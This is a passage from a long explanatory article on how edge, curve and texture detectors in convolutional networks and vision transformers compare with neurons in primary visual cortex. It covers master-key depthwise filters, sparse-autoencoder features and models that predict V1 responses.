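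The wiring is still harder to compare. Ding and colleagues used MICrONS, a dataset that combines recordings from a mouse's visual cortex with an electron-microscope map of the connections between its neurons. They examined 706 connected pairs, from only 19 sending neurons. On average, the receiving neuron scored 0.16 higher than the sender on the 0-to-1 scale of image diversity. For pairs whose fibres passed close together without connecting, the difference was 0.14.

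This small difference fits Hubel and Wiesel's idea that neurons build tolerance by combining less tolerant inputs. It doesn't show whether a two-part neuron receives fine texture signals from one group of cells and coarse signals from another, as the units in InceptionV1 do. Ding and colleagues expect that more complete maps, with several known inputs to each neuron, will let them study how the two parts arise.

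All the neurons came from mice, which see much less detail than people or monkeys. Each cycle of the "high-frequency" stripes in the boundary test spanned about 6 to 16 degrees, several times the width of a thumb at arm's length. Ding and colleagues note that people also tend to see the finer-textured region of a picture as the object, which hints at a shared strategy but does not identify the neurons responsible. They call for tests in other species, including non-human primates, whose V1 differs from the mouse's in important ways.

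## Depthwise convolutional networks and vision transformers

The classifiers in which researchers found curve and high-low frequency detectors, such as AlexNet and InceptionV1, all use ordinary convolution. Later depthwise convolutional networks instead apply a separate small filter to each channel, and vision transformers divide the image into squares and compare them with one another. If edge, line and curve detectors also form in these networks, the detectors are less likely to be by-products of one architecture.

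### One filter per channel

A unit in an ordinary convolutional layer has a separate grid of weights for every input channel. A layer with 96 input channels, 96 output channels and 7-by-7 filters therefore has 7² × 96 × 96 = 451,584 weights.

A depthwise separable layer has two steps. The depthwise step applies a separate 7-by-7 grid of weights to each of the 96 channels and doesn't combine the results. The pointwise step is a 1-by-1 convolution, like InceptionV1's conv2d1, with 96 weights for each of the 96 output units. Together, the two steps use 7² × 96 + 96² = 13,920 weights, about 3% of the ordinary layer's total.

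The split also makes the spatial filters easier to study, because there are far fewer of them. Each block in ConvNeXt, a family of classifiers from 2022, has one depthwise step followed by two pointwise steps, and only the depthwise filters combine information from different positions. ConvNeXt V2 Tiny has 6,624 of these filters in total.

### From millions of filters to eight

Zahra Babaiee and colleagues clustered millions of trained depthwise filters by shape. Most resembled a Gaussian (a bell-shaped blob), a difference of Gaussians, or a derivative of one of these. The clusters covered more than 90% of the filters in ConvNeXt models and more than 95% in ConvNeXt V2 models. This led Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues to propose, in *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis* (2025), that depthwise filters tend towards the same general set whatever the layer, training images or network design. They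 took filters from a network trained on one set of images and froze them in a network trained on another, where the filters still worked well.

In a follow-up, Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, looked for the smallest set that would do. They first removed differences in average value and strength between the filters. They then trained an autoencoder to compress each 49-number filter into one number and rebuild the filter from it. Fifty evenly spaced values of that number gave 50 candidate shapes. The researchers replaced every filter f in a trained network with the closest match of the form

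f ≈ a · f′ + b

where f′ is a candidate and a and b are constants chosen separately for each filter. They removed the candidates one at a time, always dropping the one whose loss reduced accuracy least. Accuracy in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny stayed fairly steady until about eight remained. A second search among close variants of the best ten produced the final eight.

The table gives accuracy on ImageNet when the researchers swapped filters without any retraining.

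| Network | Filters | Original | 50 candidates | 8 selected | 8 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | 6,624 | 83.0% | 75.4% | 76.7% | 0.1% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Huge | 49,632 | 86.3% | 84.0% | 82.8% | 0.1% |
| HorNet Tiny | 11,488 | 82.3% | 79.4% | 76.0% | 1.0% |

The researchers had chosen the eight filters by their effect on ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, so HorNet, a depthwise network with a different structure, is a fairer test. HorNet still lost only about 6 percentage points of accuracy. That loss also shows that the rest of the trained network depends on details of the learned filters that the eight filters only approximate.

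Babaiee and colleagues then trained networks in which the eight shapes were frozen from the start. ConvNeXt V2 Tiny reached 82.7% accuracy, compared with 82.5% for ordinary training and 82.9% for ordinary training preceded by a long pretraining stage. On Oxford Pets, with only 3,680 training images, a small ConvNeXt reached 36.3% with learned filters, 56.0% with filters copied from an ImageNet network, and 66.4% with the frozen eight. On CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images, the frozen filters did slightly worse than learned ones (96.3% against 96.9%). Freezing the filters seems to help most when there are too few images to learn good ones.

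These results show that the eight shapes are sufficient, but not that a network needs them, since some of Gavrikov and Keuper's networks with frozen random filters matched ordinarily trained ones. The random filters in the table failed in networks whose other weights had adapted to different filters. A fairer comparison would train a network around eight frozen random filters and measure how much the Gaussian-like shapes add.

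### Why the derivative of a Gaussian detects edges

Six of the eight filters approximate a first derivative, which measures how quickly a quantity changes from one position to the next. For the Gaussian G(x, y) = exp(−(x² + y²)/2σ²), the derivative from left to right is

∂G/∂x = −(x/σ²) · G(x, y)

This function is positive on one side of the centre, negative on the other and zero along the line between them. With σ = 1 and the signs reversed, its values at the central nine pixels are:

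```
-0.37   0   0.37
-0.61   0   0.61
-0.37   0   0.37
```

The pattern is close to the Sobel filter, whose middle row is twice as strong as the rows above and below. Here the ratio is 1.65, and at σ = 0.85 it would be 2. Applying such a filter has the same effect as blurring the picture slightly and then measuring the slope of its brightness, which is steepest at an edge. An edge-detecting Gabor filter has the same two regions of opposite sign at its centre, but may have more stripes outside them.

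Two of the six filters are broad, one measuring change from left to right and the other from top to bottom. The other four are narrower and off-centre, and compare neighbouring positions in each of the four directions. Besides these six, there is a filter that sharpens by strengthening the centre relative to its surroundings, and a plain Gaussian blur.

None of the eight detects diagonal edges, although trained first layers usually contain filters for many orientations. In principle two derivatives are enough, because the slope in any direction φ is

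∂φ = cos φ · ∂x + sin φ · ∂y

At 45 degrees, for example, the slope is 0.71 times the horizontal slope plus 0.71 times the vertical slope. But the formula requires the horizontal and vertical filters to act on the same image, and a depthwise network applies each filter to a different channel. The pointwise step could therefore approximate a diagonal filter only where two channels contain similar patterns.

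### Idealised filters from scale-space theory

Scale-space theory studies how an image changes as it becomes more blurred. It derives Gaussians and their derivatives as the filters that meet requirements such as treating all directions alike and never creating new structure by blurring. Theorists had justified these filters for the first stage of a vision system, where they also resemble receptive fields in the retina, thalamus and V1. The theorists had no similar argument that deeper layers need these filters.

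Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025), in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters from the "master key filters hypothesis"*, measured how well the eight learned shapes fit the theory. If one ignores the signs of its weights, a Gaussian derivative has twice as much variance along the direction in which it measures change as at right angles to it. The two broad derivative filters had ratios of 2.08 and 2.05. The four narrow ones fit less well. Their centres lay 0.56 to 0.69 pixels from the middle of the grid, compared with 0.5 for a pure difference between neighbouring pixels. In one of them, the largest positive and negative weights are 0.94 and −0.23, whereas in a pure difference they would be equal in size.

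Lindeberg and colleagues next built a formula for each filter from a blur and, where needed, a difference between neighbouring positions or a sharpening term. They tried six ways of choosing the width of the blur. The best, which matched the spread of the weights, gave 65.7% accuracy when they swapped the idealised filters into a trained ConvNeXt V2 Tiny. The eight extracted shapes gave a much higher 76.7% in the earlier study, so the differences between the formulas and the learned shapes affect a network that has not been retrained.

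Training around the filters removed nearly all of this loss:

| Depthwise filters in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Learned in the usual way | 82.794% |
| Eight extracted shapes, frozen | 82.695% |
| Eight idealised shapes, frozen | 82.545% |
| Eight idealised shapes, learned widths | 82.609% |

Each figure is the average of three training runs. The gap between learned and idealised filters is 0.25 percentage points, or about 125 of the 50,000 test photographs. This is larger than the variation between runs, but small for a network with only eight kinds of spatial filter.

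Lindeberg and colleagues used a fully trained network to decide which of the eight types to put in each of the frozen network's 6,624 places, and took the other starting weights from a pretrained network. The experiment therefore supports the claim that these shapes are good enough when suitably arranged, but it does not show how well a network would do if it had to learn the arrangement itself.

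Edge-like filters were also a minority. Of the 6,624 filters, 4,176 (63%) were plain blurs, 915 (14%) were sharpening filters and 1,533 (23%) were one of the six derivatives. *Efficient CNN Architecture Design Guided by Visualization* (2022) reports that depthwise filters in several networks usually look Gaussian where the network reduces its resolution. Blurring is useful there because keeping only every second position can otherwise turn fine stripes into false coarse ones. This cannot fully explain the blurs in ConvNeXt, which reduces resolution in separate layers with ordinary convolution. ConvNeXt's blurs are also narrow, with an average σ of about 0.8 positions, so they mix each position with its close neighbours and leave larger patterns mostly intact.

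### Edges in a feature map

A derivative filter detects edges in an image only if it is applied directly to the image. In ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, an ordinary convolution first turns each block of 4 by 4 pixels into 96 numbers, one for each channel. Even the earliest depthwise filters therefore act on feature maps, and deeper ones act on maps of increasingly complex features.

Suppose one channel responds to fur, and a row of its feature map reads 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. A left-to-right derivative filter on this channel responds where the fur begins. It outputs zero in the middle of the fur, although individual hairs produce many brightness edges there. It also outputs zero at the boundary between a black cat and a white one if the channel responds equally to both. The high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1 perform a similar subtraction on maps of fine and coarse texture.

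The spatial scale also changes, from 4 pixels between neighbouring positions in the first stage of the network to 32 in the last. A 7-by-7 filter in the last stage therefore spans 224 pixels, the full width of a standard input picture. By contrast, a V1 simple cell with a similar-looking receptive field responds to an edge in a small part of the visual field. Babaiee and colleagues note that the eight filters resemble receptive fields in mammals, but in deep layers the likeness applies only to the pattern of weights. What a deep unit detects in the picture depends on all the layers before it.

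For this reason, a list of filter shapes does not describe a circuit. To explain how ConvNeXt detects a curve, researchers would have to identify what each channel represents, then follow the pointwise weights that combine the filtered channels. The studies of the eight filters do not do this, so they describe no counterpart to the edge-to-curve circuit in InceptionV1.

### Patches and attention

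Vision transformers use sliding filters only in their first step, called the patch embedding. ViT-B/16, a widely used version, cuts a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Each colour patch contains 768 numbers, and the network computes 768 different weighted sums of them. The resulting list, called a token, represents the patch in later layers. Each weighted sum does the same arithmetic as a 16-by-16 colour filter applied once per patch, with no overlap between patches. The network then adds learned numbers to each token to mark the patch's position. One further token, the class token, belongs to no patch and collects information for the final label.

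Tokens exchange information through attention. From each token, learned weights produce three lists of numbers called a query q, a key k and a value v. The share of attention that token i gives to token j is

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

where d is the length of the query and m runs over all the tokens. Token i then receives the weighted sum Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ. If there are three tokens and the scaled matches between query and key are 2, 0 and 0, the shares are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11.

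A trained convolutional unit gives the same weight to the position on its left, for example, in every picture. In a vision transformer, the share of attention that one patch gives another depends on the contents of both, so it changes from picture to picture. Researchers therefore cannot find the connection between two patches by looking up a single weight. After attention, a small feedforward network processes each patch's token separately. Attention and the feedforward network each add their results to the token instead of replacing it, and researchers call this running total the residual stream.

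A vision transformer's embedding filters are its closest equivalent to AlexNet's first layer. Dosovitskiy and colleagues, who introduced the vision transformer in 2020, published a picture of these filters' principal components, which look like smooth waves and stripes. This is consistent with edge-detecting filters but does not establish that the network has them. Principal components summarise a whole set of filters, and individual filters may not look like them, as in Maennel and colleagues' random-label experiments.

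### Lines, corners and curves in the early layers

Better evidence comes from the activity of the layers after the embedding. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes sparse autoencoders trained on the residual streams of three transformers: a ViT-B/16 trained with labels, CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, and DINOv2, which learned from pictures alone. For each autoencoder feature, the researchers collected the pictures and individual patches that activated it most. They annotated about 6,600 features by hand, 200 in each layer they covered.

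The researchers also tested whether people found the autoencoder features easier to understand than the network's own units. They and 16 students from outside the field rated samples of both without knowing which was which. Both groups found the autoencoder features more interpretable in every layer. This suggests that looking at one unit at a time, which worked for many early units in InceptionV1, would miss more in a transformer.

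In all three transformers, features for colour and lines were common in the early layers, and features for objects became more common in later ones. The categories do not isolate edge detectors. "Line" included curved lines, and "colour" included abrupt changes of colour, so an edge detector could have been put in either category. However, the researchers list edges, curves and coarse textures among the features that transformers share with convolutional networks.

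Some early features show the effects of cutting the picture into patches. One feature in the first layer responded to L-shaped corners, but only when the corner fitted within a single patch. A corner detector in an ordinary convolutional network would be less sensitive to the corner's exact position, because the network applies it at closely spaced, overlapping positions. Other features responded to a particular row, column or patch, whatever the picture showed there. In early layers these position features picked out sharply defined places, and together they covered the whole picture.

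The patches that activate a feature most strongly can be misleading about what it detects. Attention moves information between patches, so a feature may be active at one patch because of something in another. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) argues that the usual displays of these patches work only for features tied to one location, and describes features that are not. This is probably less of a problem for line and corner features in the first layers than for later features, since attention has had fewer chances to mix information between patches.

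Researchers have begun to study when transformer features form as well as where. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, trained sparse autoencoders on every layer at many points during training. Features stabilised earlier in deeper layers than in shallow ones. Features that moved between layers did so mostly early in training, and more often towards the input. These results do not show that transformers learn objects before edges, because Järve and colleagues analysed only the class token and would have missed edge features that stay in the patch tokens. They caution that autoencoder features can change from one training run to another or mix several patterns.

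### Curve features in a transformer

Curve features are the clearest parallel with InceptionV1. The 2025 study of three transformers used synthetic images in which every patch contained a curve, and varied the curve's angle and curvature. Curve features in the second layer of the ViT each responded to curves at a specific angle, and together they covered all the angles, as InceptionV1's curve family roughly does.

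The two sets of detectors differ in scale. InceptionV1's best-known curve units prefer a radius of about 60 pixels, whereas the test curves for the transformer had to fit into patches 16 pixels wide. The tiny-curve units in InceptionV1's third layer are a closer comparison. For each angle, the tuning curves show only the strongest response over all patches and curvatures, so they show the preferred angle but not how much the response varies from one patch or curvature to another. The number of curve features may also depend on how the autoencoder divides up orientation, as with the extra curve features in InceptionV1.

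The researchers then looked for the earlier features that contribute to a later one. They estimated the importance of a connection from feature u to feature d as

I(u → d) = (slope of m with respect to d) × (slope of d with respect to u) × (u − u′)

Here m is the quantity to explain, which can be a category's score or another feature's activity, and u′ is the median activity of u. If u is 2 above its median, each unit of u adds 0.5 to d, and each unit of d adds 3 to m, then the importance is 3 × 0.5 × 2 = 3.

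For a third-layer ViT feature that responds to the upper half of a curve, this method found that colour-contrast features contributed to a line feature, line features contributed to a simpler curve feature, and lines and curves both contributed to the final feature. InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors in a similar order. Two networks with such different architectures could have developed different intermediate steps, so the similarity is some evidence for universality, although both learned from photographs.

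The researchers tested their method more thoroughly on category predictions. Across 1,500 ImageNet photographs, the selected features preserved, by their measure, 94.1% of the ViT's score for the correct category, compared with 30.2% for randomly chosen features. The selected features preserved 85.1% for DINOv2 and 82.3% for CLIP. In the ViT, removing features from a circuit reduced the activity of later features in it by 54.5%, compared with 35.6% for random circuits. These figures are averages over circuits for whole categories, so they support the method in general but are not a test of the curve circuit itself.

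Nobody has traced the curve-detecting circuit in a transformer as thoroughly as the one in InceptionV1, where the trained weights show how the smaller curves must be arranged. The transformer study averages each feature over all the patches, so its diagram shows which features contribute to a curve detector but not where the lines have to lie.

The role of attention is also unknown. Detecting a curve that fits inside one patch may not require it, because the patch's token already contains information from all of its pixels, which the feedforward steps could process. Detecting a longer curve would require some part of the network to use information from several patches and compare their positions and orientations. The researchers acknowledge that their method captures attention and the feedforward steps only indirectly and does not explain what either does.

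## Deep networks as predictors of responses in primary visual cortex

A filter can look like a simple cell's receptive field without responding as the cell does, so a stricter test is to predict how recorded neurons will respond to new photographs. Researchers build these predictive models in two main ways. In the goal-driven approach, they train a network on a task such as naming objects, freeze its weights, and fit a weighted sum of its units' responses to each neuron's recorded responses. In the data-driven approach, they train the whole network on the recordings, as Ding and colleagues did for their digital twins of mouse neurons.

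If a goal-driven network predicts V1 well, learning to recognise objects may have given it features like those in the cortex. A data-driven network can't support that conclusion, because it was trained on the neurons' responses, but it can show how simple an accurate model can be.

### An object classifier and 166 macaque neurons

In *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images*, Cadena, Denfield and colleagues (2019) tried both approaches on recordings from two awake macaques. The monkeys looked at a small target while images 2 degrees across appeared over the neurons' receptive fields for 60 milliseconds each. The researchers used 1,450 greyscale photographs from ImageNet and four synthetic textures based on each one, 7,250 images in all. They counted each neuron's impulses between 40 and 100 milliseconds after an image appeared. Of the 262 neurons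 they isolated, they kept the 166 for which the image accounted for at least 15% of the variance in the response.

Their goal-driven model used VGG-19, a classifier with 16 convolutional layers. The predicted firing rate for an image x was

r(x) = exp( Σₖ wₖ Φₖ(x) + b )

where Φₖ(x) is the response of one unit at one position in a chosen layer, and the weights wₖ and the constant b are specific to the neuron. The exponential keeps the rate positive. For the best layer, this meant fitting 25,601 numbers per neuron, more than three times the number of images. The researchers therefore penalised weights that were large or scattered across many positions and feature maps. Without these penalties, the score fell from 52% to 33%.

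The score is the fraction of explainable variance that the model explains:

score = 1 − (E − N) / (V − N)

V is the total variance of the neuron's responses, N is the part due to trial-to-trial variability, and E is the model's mean squared error. If V is 10, N is 6 and E is 8, the score is 1 − (8 − 6)/(10 − 6), or 50%.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| One linear filter per neuron, then a nonlinearity | 16.3% |
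| VGG-19, first layer | 31% |
| One-layer network trained on the recordings | 34.5% |
| Gabor filters and energy-model terms | 45.6% |
| Three-layer network trained on the recordings | 49.8% |
| VGG-19, fifth layer | 51.6% |

VGG-19 predicted the neurons best from its fifth layer and poorly from its first, although the first might be expected to match simple cells most closely. The first layer's low score is weak evidence against edge filters, because its filters cover only 3 by 3 pixels, less than a tenth of a degree at the resolution used here. Units in the fifth layer had receptive fields about 0.68 degrees across, close to what the researchers expected for these neurons. When they enlarged or shrank the images, the best layer shifted towards the one with receptive fields of a suitable size. The fifth layer at the original resolution still scored highest, but an earlier layer did almost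 as well with smaller images, so the experiment does not pair V1 with one particular layer.

The table also shows that the classical model of simple and complex cells, built from Gabor filters and energy terms, could already predict most of what the best model could. Replacing a single linear filter with this model raised the score by 29 percentage points, and replacing it in turn with VGG-19 added another 6. Cadena and colleagues emphasised the 6-point difference, concluding that V1 is several nonlinear steps away from the image and that "edge detection" is an inadequate description of what its neurons compute. Their best model still left almost half of the explainable variance unexplained.

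The network trained on recordings did nearly as well as VGG-19 but needed the full set of images, whereas VGG-19, whose features were learned on another task, did equally well with a fifth of them. Models fitted only to the simplest textures, which look much like noise, predicted responses to photographs about as well as models fitted to photographs.

### What the Gabor model was missing

To find out which neurons' responses the deeper models predicted better, Cadena and colleagues showed Gabor patterns to their trained network and computed tuning curves for every simulated neuron. The improvement over the Gabor model was about the same for simple and complex cells, and for sharply and broadly tuned ones. The Gabor model therefore seems to lack something that most V1 neurons share.

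One candidate is divisive normalisation, in which the activity of a group of neurons scales down the response of each. A simple version is

Rᵢ = eᵢ / (s + Σⱼ pⱼ eⱼ)

where eᵢ is the output of neuron i's own filter, s is a constant, and pⱼ sets how strongly neuron j contributes to the suppression. Suppose s is 1 and the group consists of the neuron itself and a neighbour that prefers the orientation at right angles, each with a weight of 1. A pattern that drives only the first neuron, with a strength of 4, gives a response of 4/5, or 0.8. Adding an equally strong pattern at right angles leaves the first neuron's filter output at 4 but reduces its response to 4/9, or 0.44. This is the suppression by patterns at right angles that Gabor filters leave out.

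*Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex* describes a model of this kind fitted to the same 166 neurons. The model closed about half the gap between a simpler model and the best deep network. Part of the deep network's advantage may therefore come from approximating a fairly simple operation that physiologists already knew about.

Comparing scores from different datasets can't settle such questions. Kindel, Christensen and Zylberberg (2019), in *Using deep learning to probe the neural code for images in primary visual cortex*, trained a network with two convolutional layers on recordings from anaesthetised macaques. Its noise-normalised correlation across 355 neurons was 0.556, or about 31% of explainable variance when squared. This is much lower than Cadena and colleagues' 49.8%, but Kindel and colleagues had only 270 photographs and kept every neuron, however unreliable.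 For neurons that fired more than five times a second on average, the correlation was 0.69, or about 48% of explainable variance.

### Two layers and sixteen filters

Du, Núñez-Ochoa and colleagues (2025), in *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*, started with a four-layer network trained on recordings and removed parts as long as it still predicted responses equally well. They recorded from 29,608 V1 neurons in six mice, using more than 32,000 photographs, and analysed the 14,504 neurons that responded reliably. They also fitted their models to Cadena and colleagues' macaque recordings.

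Networks with two convolutional layers predicted responses about as well as networks with four. In mice, the score was 31% for a single linear filter per neuron, 61% with one convolutional layer, 71% with two and 73% with three or four. In macaques, it was 56% with either two or four layers, higher than for either kind of network in the original study.

The final step, called the readout, explains much of this efficiency. For each neuron, it computes

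Σ꜀ w꜀ Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢ vⱼ A꜀(i, j)

A꜀(i, j) is the value of feature map c at column i and row j. The nonnegative weights uᵢ and vⱼ select a region of the image, and w꜀ weights each feature map. Every feature map uses the same region, so a readout from 320 maps of 10 by 10 positions needs 340 weights per neuron instead of 32,000. In mice, the shallow models outperformed an earlier design mainly because their readouts pooled over a larger area. The number of layers a model needs thus depends on how it pools, so it is a poor guide to the number of processing steps in the cortex. Cadena and colleagues had concluded that the best models need at least four nonlinear steps.

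Du and colleagues then reduced the first layer to 16 filters with little loss of accuracy. In both species, some filters were Gabor-like and others were centre-surround, with a range of sizes and stripe widths. These filters came from training on neural responses, without object labels or a penalty on activity. Such training can therefore also produce edge filters, although here the pattern could have come from the neurons' own selectivity. Bertoni and colleagues obtained a similar mixture in the first layer of their classifier when they removed its centre-surround stage.

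A single network that predicted the whole population needed a wide second layer, with 320 units. Du and colleagues suspected that each neuron used only a few of these units, so they kept the 16 shared filters and fitted a separate second layer to each neuron, with a penalty that removed unnecessary units. These "minimodels" needed an average of 32 second-layer units per neuron in mice and only 7 in macaques, and on average they predicted responses as well as the large network. First-layer filters taken from one mouse also worked for the other mice.

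In these models, V1 neurons differ from one another largely in how they combine a common set of simple filters. The minimodels are small enough to study in detail, and Du and colleagues used them to examine where a neuron's tolerance for different crops of the same texture comes from. Most of it appeared at the readout rather than building up gradually, and neurons that pooled over larger regions were more tolerant. Hubel and Wiesel's complex cells also gain tolerance by pooling. However, nobody has matched the minimodels' second-layer units to actual cells, and a different set of intermediate units might predict the same responses.

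The same proportions suited visual tasks. Two-layer networks trained to classify textures needed only 16 first-layer filters but more than 200 second-layer units for high accuracy. On a reduced version of ImageNet, networks with two convolutional layers reached 39% accuracy, compared with 43% for AlexNet.

### Networks with random weights

A goal-driven network's score supports the idea that V1 is suited to object recognition only if training raised the score. An untrained network of the same design is the obvious control. But weighted sums of random filters can act as edge filters, as they do in Gavrikov and Keuper's networks, so fitting the weights to a neuron's responses could make up for the lack of training.

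In mice, training on object recognition does not seem to improve a network's predictions of responses in visual cortex. Cadena, Sinz and colleagues (2019), in *How Well Do Deep Neural Networks Trained on Object Recognition Characterize the Mouse Visual System?*, used an ImageNet classifier to predict the responses of thousands of neurons in V1 and three other visual areas. The classifier outperformed models based on the energy model, but the same network with random weights did just as well. The four areas also did not correspond to successive layers of the network.

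A large object classifier may be a poor model of mouse visual cortex. *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system* reports much better predictions from shallower networks that took low-resolution images and learned without labels. Their best scores reached 90% of the ceiling set by how well one mouse's responses predict another's, compared with 56% for VGG16, a close relative of VGG-19. Training may therefore help a network predict mouse responses after all, if the task is something other than naming objects in sharp photographs.

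The evidence from primates is mixed. Farahat (2025) reports in a doctoral thesis that sufficiently complex convolutional networks with random weights predict responses well in early but not late visual cortex. Atlas Kazemian and colleagues tested untrained networks on the later macaque areas V4 and IT and on human brain scans. They greatly increased the number of random features in the last layer, which helped some architectures much more than others, according to ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study*. However, training images can affect predictions of V1. *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur* found that networks trained with strongly blurred photographs predicted macaque V1 neurons better than conventionally trained networks.

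In *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation convention*, Leutenegger (2026) traced one apparent advantage of random weights to a choice in the analysis. Leutenegger had previously reported that an untrained network matched human V1 better than a trained one. The data came from functional MRI, which measures activity in small blocks of tissue called voxels, each containing many neurons. The earlier comparison used representational similarity analysis, which measures how different the response patterns to each pair of images are, in the brain and in the network, and correlates the two lists of differences.

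The difficulty arises when some voxels respond more than others to every image. Suppose each voxel pattern is the sum of a profile common to all images, with strength 2, and a part specific to the image, with strength r. If the specific parts of two images have nothing in common, the correlation between the whole patterns is

4 / √( (4 + r₁²)(4 + r₂²) )

This gives a correlation of 0.8 when both images have a specific strength of 1, and 0.5 when both have a specific strength of 2. Without the common profile, the correlation would be 0 in both cases. Leaving the profile in therefore makes the analysis sensitive to how strongly V1 responds to an image, which depends largely on the image's contrast.

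In the first dataset, of three people, removing the profile reduced the untrained network's lead from 0.030 to 0.005. In the second, of eight people, the untrained network led by 0.116 when Leutenegger left the profile in, but the lead disappeared once he removed the effect of response strength. When Leutenegger instead fitted weights from the networks to each voxel, the trained network predicted better in both datasets.

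An even simpler model, with no oriented filters, had higher average scores in the fitted V1 comparison than every network tested. It measured only the brightness and local contrast in each part of the image. A voxel averages over neurons with different preferred orientations, which may hide much of their orientation signal, so this result may not apply to single cells.

Mendki, Srivastava and Soni (2026), in *Hand-Engineered Image-Computable Models Can Still Outperform DNNs in V1 Similarity*, reported at a vision science conference that hand-built models can match V1 more closely than deep networks do. Cadena and colleagues (2019) found that deep networks did better than their Gabor model, so the ranking probably depends on which hand-built model, network and measure researchers choose.

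### Neurons that prefer corners, curves and crosses

Experiments that use only bars and gratings cannot show whether a neuron prefers something more complex. Shiming Tang and colleagues therefore showed two awake macaques up to 9,500 black-and-white patterns while imaging neurons in V1. The patterns included bars and gratings, but 7,900 were curves, corners, crosses or combinations of these. About 40% of the imaged neurons preferred such complex patterns to simple bars and gratings. This share depends on the choice of patterns and on the cutoff for counting a neuron as preferring complex ones, and the recordings did not cover the deeper layers of V1.

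*Complexity and diversity in sparse code priors improve receptive field characterization of Macaque V1 neurons* (Wu, Rockwell and colleagues, 2021) used these recordings to compare two sets of 24 first-layer filters. One set contained Gabor filters at three scales and eight orientations. The other was learned from natural scenes by a convolutional form of sparse coding. Ordinary sparse coding mostly produces Gabor-like filters when it has about as many units as pixels, but with many more units it also produces detectors for corners, curves and crosses.

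Wu and colleagues froze each of two sets of filters in a one-layer network and trained only the weights from the filters to the neuron. The models with sparse coding filters predicted the responses better, and the advantage was larger for neurons that Tang and colleagues had found to prefer complex patterns. The two sets covered similar ranges of spatial frequency, so frequency is unlikely to explain the advantage.

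This result rules out a single layer of Gabor filters as an adequate model of those neurons, but the neurons may still combine Gabor-like inputs in a further step. InceptionV1 builds its corner and curve detectors from edge units in this way, and Du and colleagues' second layer could do the same.

### Features that suppress a neuron

A neuron that is already active when the animal looks at a grey screen can signal by increasing or decreasing its firing. The usual description of a feature detector also leaves out the decreases, because it covers only what makes a neuron fire.

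To look for features that reduce firing, researchers trained digital twins of 453 V1 neurons and 394 V4 neurons from macaques. They used the twins to predict responses to 1.2 million photographs and selected the images with the highest and lowest predicted responses for each neuron. They also used feature visualisation to make images that raised or lowered the predicted response. For many neurons in both areas, the least exciting images shared a recognisable feature. In V1, the exciting feature was typically an edge or grating, while the suppressing feature could differ from it in orientation, stripe width or texture.

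Classical cell types do not account for this pattern. The least exciting images for a simulated simple cell were phase-shifted versions of its preferred pattern, and those for a simulated complex cell had nothing obvious in common. The researchers gave all the images for a neuron the same overall contrast, but acknowledged that this does not fully equalise how strongly the images drive a nonlinear cell, so contrast could still contribute to the results.

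Rowekamp and Sharpee (2025), in *Computations that sustain neural feature selectivity across processing stages*, reached a related result with a model that represents excitation and suppression explicitly. They fitted it to recordings from cat V1 and from macaque V1, V2 and V4. The model has two stages. In the first, identical subunits at different positions each compute

v · x + Σₖ λₖ (gₖ · x)² + a

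where x is a patch of the image, v is an ordinary linear filter, each gₖ is a further filter and a is a constant. A positive λₖ makes gₖ excitatory and a negative one makes it suppressive. The energy model is a special case, with no linear filter and two excitatory Gabor filters a quarter of a cycle apart. The second stage combines the subunits' outputs across positions in the same linear-plus-squared form.

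In all three macaque areas, the excitatory and suppressive features of a subunit tended to be oriented at right angles. For example, a vertical edge would excite such a subunit and a horizontal edge at the same place would suppress it. Rowekamp and Sharpee interpret the two features as mutually exclusive hypotheses about the image. The pattern was not statistically significant in the cat, where only 15 neurons could be tested.

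They also compared the subunits' preferred orientation with the direction in which the second stage combines them. The two tended to agree in every area. For example, if the subunits prefer vertical edges, the second stage tends to sum vertically stacked subunits, so the neuron responds best to a long vertical contour. The agreement was strongest in cat V1 and weaker, but still significant, in the macaque areas.

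Hubel and Wiesel's scheme for simple cells and InceptionV1's line detectors have the same arrangement. Rowekamp and Sharpee, however, fitted their two-stage model to one neuron at a time, so the alignment describes how that neuron responds to images and does not identify two sets of cells.

### A fixed V1 model in front of a classifier

In 2020, Joel Dapello, Tiago Marques and colleagues found that classifiers whose units predicted macaque V1 neurons more accurately also tended to be harder to fool with adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image calculated to cause a wrong answer. They then built VOneNet by replacing a classifier's first layers with a fixed model of V1 and training the remaining layers on ImageNet.

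The fixed part contains Gabor filters whose orientations, widths and sizes follow the distributions measured in macaques. Some channels rectify the filter output like simple cells, and others use the energy model like complex cells. The model then adds noise that grows with the response, as the variability of real neurons does.

VOneNets, which replace a classifier's learned first layers with a classical model of V1, outperformed the original classifiers by an average of about 18 percentage points on a combined test of adversarial attacks and ordinary image corruptions such as blur and noise. Most of the gain came from the adversarial attacks, and accuracy on clean photographs fell by only a few points. The noise built into the V1 model was important for the gain, so the result does not show that Gabor filters alone make a classifier robust. It also does not establish that people resist such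 attacks for the same reason.

*Explaining V1 Properties with a Biologically Constrained Deep Learning Architecture* (2023) adds biology in a different way, by building mechanisms such as centre-surround antagonism into the early layers of ResNet50, a widely used classifier. It applies difference-of-Gaussians filters after an ordinary convolution. The network can still learn its other early filters, so researchers can test which biological mechanisms bring its units closer to V1.

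### The dispute over prediction scores

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues challenged the use of prediction scores in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022). They pointed out that most comparisons use photographs without varying one property while holding the others constant. A network could therefore predict a brain's responses from features that merely accompany the ones the brain uses. For example, an object's shape and texture usually go together in photographs, so a network that relies on texture could predict the responses of a brain that relies on shape.

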